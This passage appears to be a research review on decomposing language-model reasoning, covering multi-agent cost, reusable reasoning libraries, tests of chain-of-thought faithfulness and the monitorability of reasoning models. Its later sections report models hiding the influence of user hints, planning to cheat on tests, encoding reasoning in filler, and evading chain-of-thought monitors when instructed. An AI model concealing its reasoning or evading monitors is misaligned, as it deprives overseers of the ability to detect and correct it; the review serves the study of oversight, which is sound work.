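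Adding roles may do little to improve results, even when each role has a sensible purpose. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), Dylan, Brennan and colleagues optimised the prompts for a single agent and for a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, giving each prompt search the same number of model calls. On 134 simulated household tasks, the team succeeded 76.9% of the time and the single agent 75.4%, a difference well within chance, but the team made 1.8 times as many calls per task. All of the measurable improvement came from the executor's prompt. The model had only 7 billion parameters and no further training, so a stronger model might make better use of the roles.

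Whether decomposition helps depends on the structure of the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu et al., 2025) tested 260 combinations of models, tasks and arrangements with matched computing budgets. Agents working under a central coordinator performed 80.8% better than a single agent on financial analysis. On a planning game where each step constrained the next, every multi-agent arrangement performed 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. Extra agents also tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already got more than about 45% right, so decomposition may stop helping on some tasks as models improve.

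Jwalapuram and colleagues found much the same with newer models when software decided how to divide the task. They tested six automated design methods with models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The resulting systems cost up to ten times as much as a vote over five chains of thought and rarely beat it, except on very hard maths problems. Half of the 14 final designs from one method just ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers.

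A division designed by people did far better. Jwalapuram and colleagues made 588 problems about investors' share purchases. The task was to find when each investor could reach a profit target and who would get there first or last, using price tables that contained a lot of irrelevant data. In their system, one model call turned the question into a structured description, and other calls found each investor's prices and did the calculations. Ordinary code ran the investors' branches in parallel and compared the final dates. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 57.0% with the five-answer vote to 96.5%, at a similar cost. GPT-4o didn't improve, because it still made too many mistakes in finding and calculating the numbers.

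This is the best evidence here that explicit decomposition can still be worth using with a capable reasoning model. GPT-5 improved despite starting well above Kim and colleagues' 45% threshold, so that threshold isn't a firm rule. However, the researchers built the problems to have separable parts, and some of the improvement may have come from replacing model steps with code. Decomposition also cost about as much as five chains of thought, so a single chain would have been much cheaper. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro date from 2025, and newer models may be able to solve these problems in one call or write the necessary code themselves.

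## Reusing reasoning across problems

A system that answers many questions will often repeat work. If one user asks when the author of *The Boy in the Striped Pyjamas* was born and another asks where, the system has to identify the author to answer either question. If it stored "John Boyne" the first time, it wouldn't have to find the name again. Besides the results of sub-functions, a system can store the network's internal state after it has read some text, or a general procedure for solving a kind of problem.

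| What the system stores | What has to match | Work it saves |
|---|---|---|
| The exact result of a sub-function | The sub-function and everything its result depends on | The whole step |
| The model's internal state after a stretch of text | The model, and every token from the start of the prompt | Reading that text again |
| A general procedure | The conditions under which the procedure works | Finding the method, but not applying it |

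### When stored work is still valid

Suppose the correct output of a sub-function depends on z and another detail, w, but the system stores the result under z alone. Two questions with the same z but different values of w will then get the same stored answer, which will be wrong for at least one of them if their correct answers differ. A fresh call can make the same mistake, as with the two authors who share a name, but a stored result can repeat it whenever a later question has the same z.

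The missing detail is often one that nobody thinks of as an input. The name of the President's wife depends on the date, and the total of a set of accounts depends on which version of the file the model read. A safe system includes such details in the interface, but each one makes matches rarer. Ought's cautious rule allows an action to be reused only in an identical context, so "Who wrote this book?" and "Who is the author of this book?" count as different questions. Reuse works best when the interface contains everything the result depends on and very little else.

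Storing the model's internal state is safer, because a decoder's activations for the start of a prompt don't depend on what comes later. If a thousand prompts begin with the same instructions, a server can compute those activations once and load them each time, and the model continues as if it had just processed the text. In the earlier example of ten separate calls that used 6,900 tokens, this would avoid reprocessing 4,500 tokens of instructions. But one changed token can alter the activations at every later position, so the shared text has to come first. The model still has to generate all of its reasoning.

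A stored procedure can be reused on problems with different values. The rule "add the two counts and subtract the overlap" works for dice, playing cards or survey answers. But somebody has to judge whether the procedure's conditions hold. For example, multiplying the probabilities of two events to find the chance that both happen gives wrong answers when the events affect each other.

### A handbook of procedures

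Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Reuse*, had a model write its own handbook. The model first solves a problem with a chain of thought. It then reads its solution and writes a critique covering mistakes and any general rules that would have shortened the work. In a third call, it turns the critique into "behaviours", each with a name and a short instruction. When a new problem arrives, a program retrieves behaviours that seem relevant and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. In one example, a model was asked for the probability that the product of two dice is a multiple of 5. It added the cases where the first die shows a 5 to those where the second does, then cited the behaviour for inclusion and exclusion and subtracted the double five, which it had counted twice.

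The researchers used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, to write the handbooks. They tested the handbooks on the same model and on Qwen3-32B. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the handbook contained 785 behaviours drawn from 1,000 training questions. Every MATH question has a topic label, so the researchers supplied each test question with all the behaviours for its topic, such as the 113 for algebra.

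The AIME, a harder American competition, has no such labels. The handbook for it had 1,457 behaviours, drawn from 16 solutions to each of the 60 questions in the 2022 and 2023 exams. For each question in the 2024 and 2025 exams, the program turned the question and the behaviours into vectors and selected the 40 behaviours closest to the question.

With the handbooks, the models wrote up to 46% fewer tokens, with similar or better accuracy. This figure excludes the tokens in the behaviours that the model has to read. Didolkar and colleagues point out that a server can compute the internal state for the behaviours in advance. That is easy on MATH, where every algebra question can begin with the same list. On the AIME, each question gets its own selection of 40 behaviours, so two prompts will rarely start with the same text.

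A handbook can also preserve mistakes. The researchers built the MATH handbook from all the model's solutions, correct or not. The AIME handbook includes a wrong formula for the radius of a mixtilinear incircle, which touches two sides of a triangle and the inside of the circle through its corners. For an equilateral triangle whose outer circle has radius 1, the formula gives 1/6 instead of the correct 2/3. A model that uses this formula will get such problems wrong even if the program retrieves entries perfectly.

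Didolkar and colleagues also trained the behaviours into the weights, so that a model no longer has to retrieve and read them. The 70B model solved each training problem using a prompt that included behaviours from its own earlier attempt. Four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters then learned to reproduce these solutions without seeing the behaviours. On the AIME, they did better than models trained on ordinary solutions at nearly every token limit, and they wrote less. The two sets of training solutions were about equally accurate (44.4% and 42.7%), so the improvement probably came from how the solutions were written. But nobody can open the weights and correct a single behaviour, which is also true of other modules a model acquires through training.

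Stored behaviours don't always make the output shorter. When the 70B model retried an AIME question using behaviours from 16 earlier attempts at it, it was up to 10% more accurate than when it revised a single attempt, but it wrote more tokens. Some of the higher accuracy may come from having 16 attempts to learn from instead of one.

### Retrieving single steps

A behaviour is a piece of advice, and the model has to work out where to apply it. In *Retrieval-of-Thought*, Ahmed, Khan and colleagues (2025) store solution steps and try to assemble them into a plan. They split about 3,340 solution templates into steps and linked each step to the next one in its template and to similar steps in other templates. The program filters the steps by subject, using labels the researchers added to the test problems by hand. It then picks a starting step that resembles the question, preferably one that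 opens a template, and follows the links for up to eight steps.

The method is meant to combine steps from different solutions, but its scoring formula makes this rare. Each candidate step gets a score of at most 1 for its similarity to the question, and the next step in the current template gets an extra 1. Unless that next step has no similarity to the question, the published formula selects it over any step from another template, so the method follows one stored solution to its end before moving to another.

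Ahmed and colleagues report up to 40% fewer output tokens, 82% less delay and 59% lower cost, while maintaining accuracy. They saved the most by putting the retrieved steps inside the model's own reasoning, as if the model had written them. The table averages their results for this version over four maths exams. The token counts include the prompt.

| Qwen3 model (parameters) | Accuracy, chain of thought | Accuracy, retrieved steps | Tokens, chain of thought | Tokens, retrieved steps |
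|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.6% | 5.4% | 10,102 | 3,736 |
| 1.7 billion | 45.2% | 31.9% | 10,679 | 7,998 |
| 4 billion | 65.6% | 66.6% | 9,620 | 8,490 |
| 8 billion | 65.7% | 62.5% | 10,821 | 9,672 |
| 14 billion | 77.2% | 68.9% | 9,226 | 9,196 |

The 59% cost reduction comes from the smallest model, which got no questions right on two of the exams. Retrieval reduced the number of tokens per correct answer only for the 4-billion and 8-billion models, by 13% and 6%. The table doesn't support the claim that models of all sizes maintained their accuracy, although differences of a few points may be due to chance because each exam has at most 40 questions. Retrieval took about 0.04 seconds per question.

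### Retrieving skill cards

In *Thinking with Reasoning Skills*, Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026) store a short card for each solved problem. Each card lists when a method applies, what to do, what to avoid, what to check and where the method might fail. A stronger model writes the cards from failed attempts as well as successful ones. For maths problems, the program finds one card by matching keywords. For programming problems, it also searches by meaning and adds five cards to the prompt.

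The researchers built the maths library from 93,000 problems and tested it on 10,000 others. The table shows how the cards changed each model's results, with accuracy changes in percentage points.

| Model | Maths: accuracy | Maths: tokens written | Maths: cost | Code: accuracy | Code: tokens written | Code: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.7 | −18.5% | −17.5% | −0.3 | −15.5% | −14.8% |
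| Doubao Seed | −0.2 | −59.1% | −53.8% | +0.8 | −10.3% | −6.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | −22.4% | −16.9% | +4.1 | +1.9% | +4.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | +1.8 | −20.6% | −6.9% | +2.4 | −33.9% | −6.3% |

Cost fell less than the number of output tokens because the cards made the prompts longer. GPT-4o-mini wrote a third fewer tokens on the programming problems, but the longer prompts offset most of the saving.

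These results are stronger than those of Ahmed and colleagues, since accuracy hardly fell anywhere. But the cards may not be the only reason the maths solutions were shorter. The default prompt for Doubao also set a token limit, and the one for GPT-OSS allowed at most five words per step. In a separate maths test with a newer Doubao model, keyword retrieval left the average output at 2,240 tokens and lowered accuracy from 95.9% to 95.5%. The programming results are clearer evidence of the cards' effect, because those prompts contained only the cards and the problem.

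### When reuse pays for itself

None of the savings so far include the cost of building the library. Let B be that cost, and let A_old and A_new be the cost per question without and with stored reasoning. After N questions, the totals are N·A_old and B + N·A_new. Reuse is cheaper once

N > B / (A_old − A_new).

A library that takes a million tokens to build and saves 2,000 per question has to be used on 500 questions to make up for the tokens used to build it. If A_new is as large as A_old, the library saves no tokens on each question, so it never makes up for them.

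A_new has to include the questions that the library doesn't help with. Suppose a stored procedure saves s tokens on a share h of questions, while searching for procedures and reading them uses the equivalent of c tokens on every question. The average saving is hs − c, so the library can't recover the tokens used to build it unless h is above c/s. With s = 1,000 and c = 100, more than one question in ten has to benefit. The million-token library would then need 10,000 questions to break even if 20% benefited, or 2,000 if 60% did.

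The formula gives a lower limit on how many questions a library of solved problems must serve to break even. If a system solves M problems from scratch to build its library, and later questions of similar difficulty use a fraction r fewer tokens, then B is at least M·A_old and the saving per question is r·A_old. Breaking even takes at least M/r questions. For the 93,000 maths problems of Zhao and colleagues, that is about 157,000 questions at Doubao's 59% saving and 415,000 at GPT-OSS's 22%, not counting the tokens used to write or read cards. For the 960 solutions in the AIME handbook, it is about 2,100 questions even at a 46% saving. A company that has already answered many similar questions could reuse those solutions and would only need to summarise them.

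The break-even point also depends on what the method is compared with. *Offline Guidance, Online Reasoning* (2026) stores a large model's feedback for small models to use later. Building the store cost about $52.80 in large-model fees, as much as 7.4 rounds of testing with direct feedback from the large model, so the store is cheaper from the eighth round. It would never save money compared with small models that get no feedback, though it might be worth paying for if it made them more accurate.

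Some published estimates of when reuse saves tokens assume, rather than measure, how many tokens a model would use without it. For example, *A Frozen 12B Beats Frontier Models on Verified Work* (2026) reports that verifying and storing methods for nine families of problems took 16,579 tokens, and that answering questions with them then took none. It estimates that this breaks even after 17 to 34 questions, assuming that a model would otherwise write 500 to 1,000 tokens per answer. The estimate is plausible for routine problems that fit a stored method exactly.

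### A measured crossover

*Librarian Agents* (Singh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both sides of the formula for questions about collections of documents. A builder model reads a collection before anyone asks a question and organises it into folders of summaries, with links to the originals. A second model then uses the folders to answer questions. The researchers trained the builder with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the second model answered correctly, and compared it with the same builder before training.

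| | Untrained builder | Trained builder |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens to build the folders | 127,683 | 178,926 |
| Tokens to answer a question | 1,238 | 9,346 |
| Questions answered correctly | 24% | 64% |

The trained builder's folders take more tokens to build and to use, so their total is higher no matter how many questions are asked. Singh and colleagues therefore divide the tokens per question by the share of correct answers. With ten questions per collection, the trained builder used 33.8% fewer tokens per correct answer. The two were equal on this measure at 31 questions (uncertainty range 18 to 54).

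The published averages imply that the trained builder uses fewer tokens per correct answer than the untrained one when a collection has fewer than 31 questions, and more when it has more than 31. As the number of questions grows, the tokens used for building shrink towards zero per question, leaving about 14,700 tokens per correct answer for the trained builder and 5,100 for the untrained one. The figure of 31 is an extrapolation, because each collection had only 7 to 10 test questions.

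This isn't a reason to prefer the untrained builder, which gets three quarters of the questions wrong. Tokens per correct answer would be the right measure if users could easily spot wrong answers and ask again, but often they can't. The comparison also doesn't count the training of the builder, and it gives no break-even point against ordinary document search, which needs much less preparation. On a separate set of questions, the same answering model was right 75% of the time with the trained builder's folders and 44% of the time with the best search method.

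The links to the originals matter because the builder writes its summaries without seeing the questions, so it may leave out details that an answer depends on. One question was about which team a video game player had come from. The summaries left this out, but the answering model found it by following a link to the original document. When the researchers replaced the folders with one flat list of files, accuracy stayed about the same, but the answering model read about 50% more tokens to navigate the files.

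### How much the problems have to overlap

A library is more useful when new problems resemble old ones. Zhao and colleagues varied the size of their maths library and tested GPT-OSS on 500 fixed questions. It got 90.6% right without cards, 85.2% with cards from a library of 2,500, and 91.2% with the full library of 93,000. The program always returns the closest card, and in a small library that card may describe a different kind of problem. However, accuracy was lower with 30,000 cards than with 10,000, so it didn't rise steadily with library size.

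They also built a library of 7,616 cards from older competition problems and tested it with five models on recent exams. On one of the 2024 AIME papers, the models wrote 11.4% less on average and scored 2.5 points higher. On the 2026 AIME, they wrote slightly more, the cost rose by 7.3% and accuracy didn't improve. The 2024 exam may have had more in common with the stored problems, but its questions may also have appeared in the models' training data.

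The best way to search depends on the subject. In maths, searching by meaning lowered accuracy by 1.1 points, and matching keywords lowered it by 0.4. Zhao and colleagues suggest that searching by meaning finds hints that sound relevant but belong to problems with a different structure. In programming, where two differently worded problems may need the same algorithm, combining both methods left accuracy unchanged, while keywords alone lowered it slightly. In the handbook method, the program searches only once, before the model starts, so it can't find a behaviour for a difficulty that appears partway through. Didolkar and colleagues suggest training models to consult the handbook as they work.

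Even when problems overlap closely, reusing reasoning doesn't guarantee shorter output. Ahmed and colleagues made copies of exam questions with different numbers, built a library of reasoning steps from the copies, and tested models on the originals. Putting the retrieved steps in the prompt raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77% to 89% but didn't reduce how much it wrote. With the steps placed inside their reasoning instead, all four models wrote at least 20% less, but three of them became less accurate.

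Better performance with a library also doesn't show that the system reused anything. LEGO-Prover, a system that writes formal proofs, saves lemmas for later use, and according to *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024), its designers described them as modular and reusable. But *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) found that lemmas the system had retrieved contributed to other successful proofs no more often than lemmas it hadn't, which suggests that the lemmas were too specific to reuse. Splitting a proof into lemmas may still help such a system, but the benefit comes from decomposing that one problem.

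There is less evidence outside maths and code. Ahmed and colleagues built a second library for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. With the library's steps in the prompt, the three largest models wrote 12% to 19% less and scored 2 to 3 points higher. With the steps inside the reasoning, the same models wrote 45% to 68% less but scored 4 to 15 points lower. *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026) tested stored skills on four sets of tasks in which a model uses tools and responds to users. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 3 to 5 times as many tokens with its reasoning mode on. On all four sets, giving it a stored skill with reasoning off balanced success and token use better than switching between having reasoning on and off.

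Skills can be expensive when a task needs little reasoning. Zhao and colleagues deliberately gave models maths cards for short classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. Average accuracy fell by 1 point for Doubao and rose by 1.75 points for GPT-OSS, while costs rose by 76% and 59% respectively. A system that handles a mix of questions therefore needs a way to decide when not to use the library.

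## Whether the written steps explain the answer

A model can reach the answer 1971 before it writes the name "John Boyne", so its written steps may not be faithful, meaning they may not reflect the process that produced the answer. Nobody can observe that whole process, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly by changing the written reasoning or the prompt and checking whether the answer changes.

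### Cutting, corrupting and biasing

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 100 chains of thought per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In the truncation test, they cut each chain short after each sentence in turn and had the model answer from the part that remained. If the answer stays the same with no reasoning, the model may have written its reasoning after the conclusion was certain.

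In the corruption test, a language model adds a mistake to one sentence of the reasoning, and the original model continues from there. One chain had correctly worked out 24% of 30%. After the mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model got 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

The table shows some of the results. A score of 0 means the answer never changed, and higher scores mean it changed more often.

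| Questions | Cutting the reasoning short | Adding a mistake | Accuracy gained from chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA, algebra problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
| LogiQA, logic problems | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 point |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 4.4 points |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.7 points |
| ARC Easy, school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 points |

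Writing out the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems but less than 10% on the science questions. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model depends more on its written reasoning when it can't do the task without writing out the steps. This fits the theory that long calculations need written intermediate results. It could also explain why larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. But on the logic problems, the reasoning affected the answers without improving them.

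Replacing the reasoning with dots didn't improve accuracy, and paraphrasing it made little difference. So this model probably wasn't using the extra tokens for hidden computation or encoding information in its choice of words. This may not hold for newer models, since DeepSeek-V3 did benefit from meaningless filler in experiments by Brauer and colleagues.

Truncating or corrupting the written reasoning can't reveal an influence that the reasoning leaves out. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a test for such influences, in which they added to the prompt a hint that the model was unlikely to mention, such as the user's own guess. If the hint changes the answer but the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning doesn't fully explain the answer.

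### One context or several

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) used all three tests to find out whether dividing a question makes the reasoning more faithful. An early Anthropic model, with the same base model as Claude 1.3, answered 300 questions from each of four sets. HotpotQA and StrategyQA contain questions that divide naturally into steps, such as whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The other two sets were OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA.

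The researchers compared an ordinary chain of thought with two kinds of decomposition. In chain-of-thought decomposition, the model writes subquestions and answers them in a single context, where it can see the original question. In factored decomposition, the model first lists subquestions, some of which may depend on the answers to others. When a subquestion is ready to be answered, a program sends it to a new context that contains nothing else about the problem. The model then puts the answers into the remaining subquestions and revises the list if necessary. Once it has enough information, the model receives the original question with all the subquestions and their answers in a final call, and chooses an option.

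| | Chain of thought | Subquestions in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to truncation | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy under bias, in points | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

The truncation score is the area between two lines on a graph. One line shows how often the model gives its original answer as it receives more of the reasoning, and the other is fixed at 100%. The score is zero if truncation never changes the answer.

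The shared-context method separates the effect of the format from the effect of isolation. Writing subquestions in one context accounts for most of the increase in sensitivity to mistakes, from 9.6% to 28.7%. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggest that this format makes it clearer how each answer affects the next step. For example, if the model has written that The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004, changing 1996 to 2006 reverses the conclusion. But the format barely affected truncation sensitivity, and it made the model more susceptible to bias. Both measures improved substantially only when the model answered the subquestions in separate contexts.

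The bias figures are averages of two tests. In the first, the user suggested a wrong answer but asked for the model's opinion. Accuracy fell by 21.3 points with chain of thought, 29.1 with subquestions in one context and 9.2 with factored decomposition. In the second, the correct option in every worked example was A. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points with chain of thought and 2.8 with subquestions in one context, but rose by 2.1 with factored decomposition, a gain that Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute to noise. The evidence that isolation reduces bias therefore comes almost entirely from the first test.

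Isolation should reduce the influence of a user's suggested answer, because a subquestion like "When did The Shins form?" doesn't include the suggestion. In a shared context, the model still sees the suggestion while answering each subquestion. Factored decomposition doesn't remove this influence completely, because the model must read the original question to write the subquestions and again to choose the final answer.

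Calls with different roles aren't isolated if they all read the same conversation. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) makes this point about systems whose agents exchange long messages, which can spread irrelevant or outdated information. Its own system gives each role a separate call with no shared history and passes on only selected results. MAKER's designers isolated its calls in a similar way, but they did so for reliability and didn't test faithfulness.

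### How much the experiment supports isolation

The final prompts differed in a way that could explain part of the result. With factored decomposition, the researchers told the model that the answers to the subquestions were correct and that it should "defer to them on all matters". With the other two methods, they only asked for the most likely answer based on the reasoning. A model that follows instructions will change its answer more often when someone corrupts text it was told to trust. The text still influences the answer, but the instruction may cause some of the effect that the researchers attribute to isolation. Giving all three methods the same final instruction would separate the two effects.

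With factored decomposition, much of the reasoning also had no visible effect on the answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that more than two thirds of the corrupted samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed the answer. If that share holds for factored decomposition, where only 33.6% of answers changed, the model kept its original answer in at least half of the samples with such errors. For chain of thought, the figure would be at least 85%.

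The worked examples may have favoured factored decomposition too. The researchers chose the 14 example questions for that method, then reused them for the others. They also repeatedly adjusted the examples to fix problems such as subquestions that made no sense on their own. For every method, the model produced five samples, and a second model trained to predict human preferences picked the best. The tests therefore examined only the selected reasoning, which may differ from what a model writes when it answers once.

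### What isolation costs

Factored decomposition was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought. When the model answered directly, with worked examples in the prompt but no reasoning, its accuracy was 79.7%. Chain of thought raised this by 6.3 points, and factored decomposition raised it by only a third as much.

| Questions | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
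| HotpotQA | 77.0% | 87.3% | 83.0% |
| StrategyQA | 79.0% | 87.0% | 83.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 88.0% | 91.0% | 85.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 74.7% | 78.7% | 75.3% |

Answering subquestions in separate calls did worse on OpenBookQA than using no reasoning. Many OpenBookQA questions concern a single principle of elementary science, so dividing them may help little. The model also left necessary context out of some subquestions, so the isolated calls couldn't answer them, and it sometimes repeated the same subquestion instead of adding the missing detail. Losing information between calls also makes separate calls less reliable on other tasks.

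The accuracy ranking reverses when the user suggests a wrong answer. Subtracting the drops from the original scores gives about 73% for factored decomposition, 65% for chain of thought and 57% for subquestions in one context. Isolation could therefore improve both accuracy and faithfulness where prompts often contain misleading opinions, such as requests to check somebody's work. Radhakrishnan and colleagues are uncertain how further training would affect the trade-off between the two, though they say it may lead to methods that are both accurate and faithful.

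### Why sensitivity isn't proof

Let q be the question, r the written reasoning and a the answer. *CASE* (2026), which proposes a training method for more faithful reasoning, describes the ideal as a chain from q to r to a, with probability

p(r | q) · p(a | r).

The answer then depends on the question only through the reasoning. In practice, the question stays in the context, so the probability is

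p(r | q) · p(a | q, r).

If a model has the question in context when it gives its final answer, it can interpret its written reasoning more easily, but it can also answer directly from the question without using that reasoning. Tests that truncate or corrupt the reasoning check for this shortcut. Factored decomposition prevents the shortcut on the subquestions, but not in the final call to the model.

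Closing the shortcut completely wouldn't guarantee faithful reasoning, because something that r doesn't mention may have shaped it. Suppose a user suggests option B, and the model writes a persuasive argument for B without mentioning the suggestion. The answer changes if researchers delete or corrupt the argument, so the reasoning passes both tests. But a reader would think the argument led the model to B, when the suggestion had determined which argument it wrote. The method with subquestions in one context seems to have had this problem, since its reasoning influenced the answer more than an ordinary chain of thought did, yet the model followed the user's suggestion more often. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) describes the general pattern in its subtitle, which states that reasoning "mitigates (yet masks)" the tendency to agree with users.

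Low sensitivity doesn't prove that the written steps are unfaithful either. A network might identify John Boyne internally, find 1971, and then write out those two steps. The text would be accurate, but deleting it wouldn't change the answer. A model may also notice an inserted mistake and correct it, and in a corruption test this would look the same as ignoring the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues therefore use each test to rule out one kind of failure and treat none as conclusive. Evidence from inside the network can help distinguish these cases. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts individual steps and also analyzes the model's internal states, using tasks in arithmetic, logic and matching brackets.

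### Where bias can enter a decomposed answer

Even if every isolated call answers its subquestion without bias, the model still has to choose the subquestions. One TruthfulQA question is about when you should watch out for vampires, and one of the options is that you shouldn't, because they aren't real. Working in a single context, the model first established that vampires are fictional. It then generated subquestions about when they are active in mythology and when you would need to watch out for them according to it, and chose "at night". The subanswers are all reasonable, but the last two subquestions are relevant only if the question is about folklore. Isolated calls would probably have given the same answers, and the written steps would not explain why the model had chosen subquestions about mythology.

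Current methods also don't guarantee that the subquestions match the original question. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) checked 120 decompositions by Qwen2.5-72B and judged 103 (85.8%) valid, meaning that the steps were consistent with the question and kept its intended structure. A decomposition could meet that standard and still omit a consideration that would have favoured another answer.

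A decomposition can also be too coarse to explain anything. In one of the worked examples that Radhakrishnan and colleagues gave the model, the question is whether Michael Jackson was born in the United States, and the only subquestion repeats it. The final answer depends entirely on the written subanswer, so the example would do well on a truncation test, but all the reasoning took place inside one call.

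The final call can also introduce bias. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that the subanswers sometimes supported more than one option, and the model chose between them without saying why. The choice could still be correct, but if a user had suggested one of those options, the suggestion could have determined the choice.

Another experiment by Radhakrishnan and colleagues shows that isolating subquestions can change a model's behaviour without making its reasoning more faithful. In 600 questions about philosophy, politics and language research, users described their own views before asking for the model's opinion. A model that ignored the user should disagree about half the time. The tested model disagreed in 4.7% of its answers with chain of thought, 5.2% with subquestions in one context and 14.7% with factored decomposition. The researchers don't count this as a gain in faithfulness, because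 the chains of thought openly discussed the user's views, so the influence was already visible. Factored decomposition probably agreed less often because its subquestions left out information about the user. Leaving it out would be harmful if the answer should depend on it, for instance if the user had mentioned a medical condition.

### Reasoning models

*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought, mentioned the hints that influenced their answers significantly more often than ordinary models did. But Anthropic researchers found in the same year that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the hint in only 39% of the answers that a hint had influenced.

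The measured rate of acknowledgement depends on the grading criteria, because a model can acknowledge a hint only partly. For example, it might write that the user prefers B and then argue for B on other grounds. One grader could count this as acknowledging the hint, while another could require the model to say that it followed the user's preference. A single percentage from this kind of test is therefore a poor estimate of how faithful a model is in general.

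A longer chain of thought may not explain the answer more fully. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that reasoning models often settle on an answer well before they stop writing, and that the later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged. Some of those steps may be real checks that found nothing wrong, but a reader can't tell from the text alone which steps could have changed the result.

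Much of the recent research is about monitorability, which is how well someone reading the chain of thought can detect or predict a model's behaviour. This is a less demanding standard than faithfulness, because a monitor can catch a model that plans to cheat on a test if the plan appears anywhere in the text, even if the rest of the reasoning is irrelevant. Monitoring may be easier on difficult tasks, because a model that has to write down intermediate results to complete a long calculation can't do all of its reasoning inside one forward pass.

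*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warned that the opportunity to monitor models through their written reasoning might not last. Reinforcement learning that rewards only correct results does nothing to keep the reasoning readable. Training the chain of thought to look acceptable could teach the model to leave out what a monitor would object to. New architectures might also do more of their reasoning in activations, as looped transformers do, and write less of it down.

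OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they are better evidence of what it can leave out of its reasoning than of how often it does so in ordinary use. OpenAI's other evaluations found Astra better aligned overall. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit models that don't depend on the chain of thought.

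Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which alarmed several AI safety experts. Their main concern was that other companies would adopt the technique and extend it until people could no longer read any of the reasoning, not that it had necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

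Training may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a method that encourages a chain of thought to retain information about the model's output, without specifying in advance which behaviour a monitor will look for. The researchers tested it on models they had deliberately made harder to monitor, for example by compressing the reasoning or training against a monitor. The method substantially restored monitorability in these models, and it also helped monitors predict the behaviour of models that hadn't been degraded. However, text can predict the output well without describing how the model produced it, so these results don't establish that the reasoning became more faithful.

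These studies of reasoning models mostly examine a single chain of thought, and none repeats the comparison between shared and isolated contexts. The closest recent counterpart is in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026), which includes a form of factored decomposition as a baseline. One of its questions describes what two coworkers did last week, gives their sexes, and asks who is the stronger engineer. The subquestion describes the work but omits the sexes. The final prompt tells the model to use only the subanswers, but it also contains the original question, including the coworkers' sexes, so this step relies on the model following the instruction.

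The direct evidence that isolation matters more than format therefore comes mainly from one 2023 model. A newer model might write better subquestions and lose less accuracy. It might also be better at inferring the larger question from an isolated subquestion, which would weaken the isolation. But if models do more of their reasoning in activations, separate calls will have an advantage over a chain of thought, because each call can use only what it receives and what the model already knows. As long as the calls exchange plain text, people can read everything that passes between them.

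## Whether a decomposed process is easier to check and repair

Even when people can read everything that passes between calls, there may be too much to check. If a person spent ten seconds on each of the 1,048,575 moves in MAKER's Towers of Hanoi run, checking the solution would take about 2,900 hours. A faithful record of reasoning can still be too long or too tangled to inspect, so faithfulness doesn't establish whether people can find a mistake and fix that part without disrupting the rest.

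### Supervising the process instead of the outcome

Ought wanted to divide up reasoning largely so that people could supervise it. Ought (2022) distinguishes outcome supervision, in which developers adjust a system according to how good its final results are, from process supervision, in which they judge whether each step is a sensible way to do its part of the work. Engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope on the basis of process, because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it. Ought calls factored cognition a prerequisite for process supervision of language models, since a person can only judge steps that are explicit.

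One argument for process supervision is that some tasks have no outcomes to learn from. Nobody can wait thirty years to find out whether a forecast about a vaccine was right, but people can check whether the forecaster found the relevant trials and threw out the badly designed ones. The other argument is that a capable system may learn to exploit flaws in outcome measures. It has less opportunity to do so if people understand each component's role and approve the component for performing that role well.

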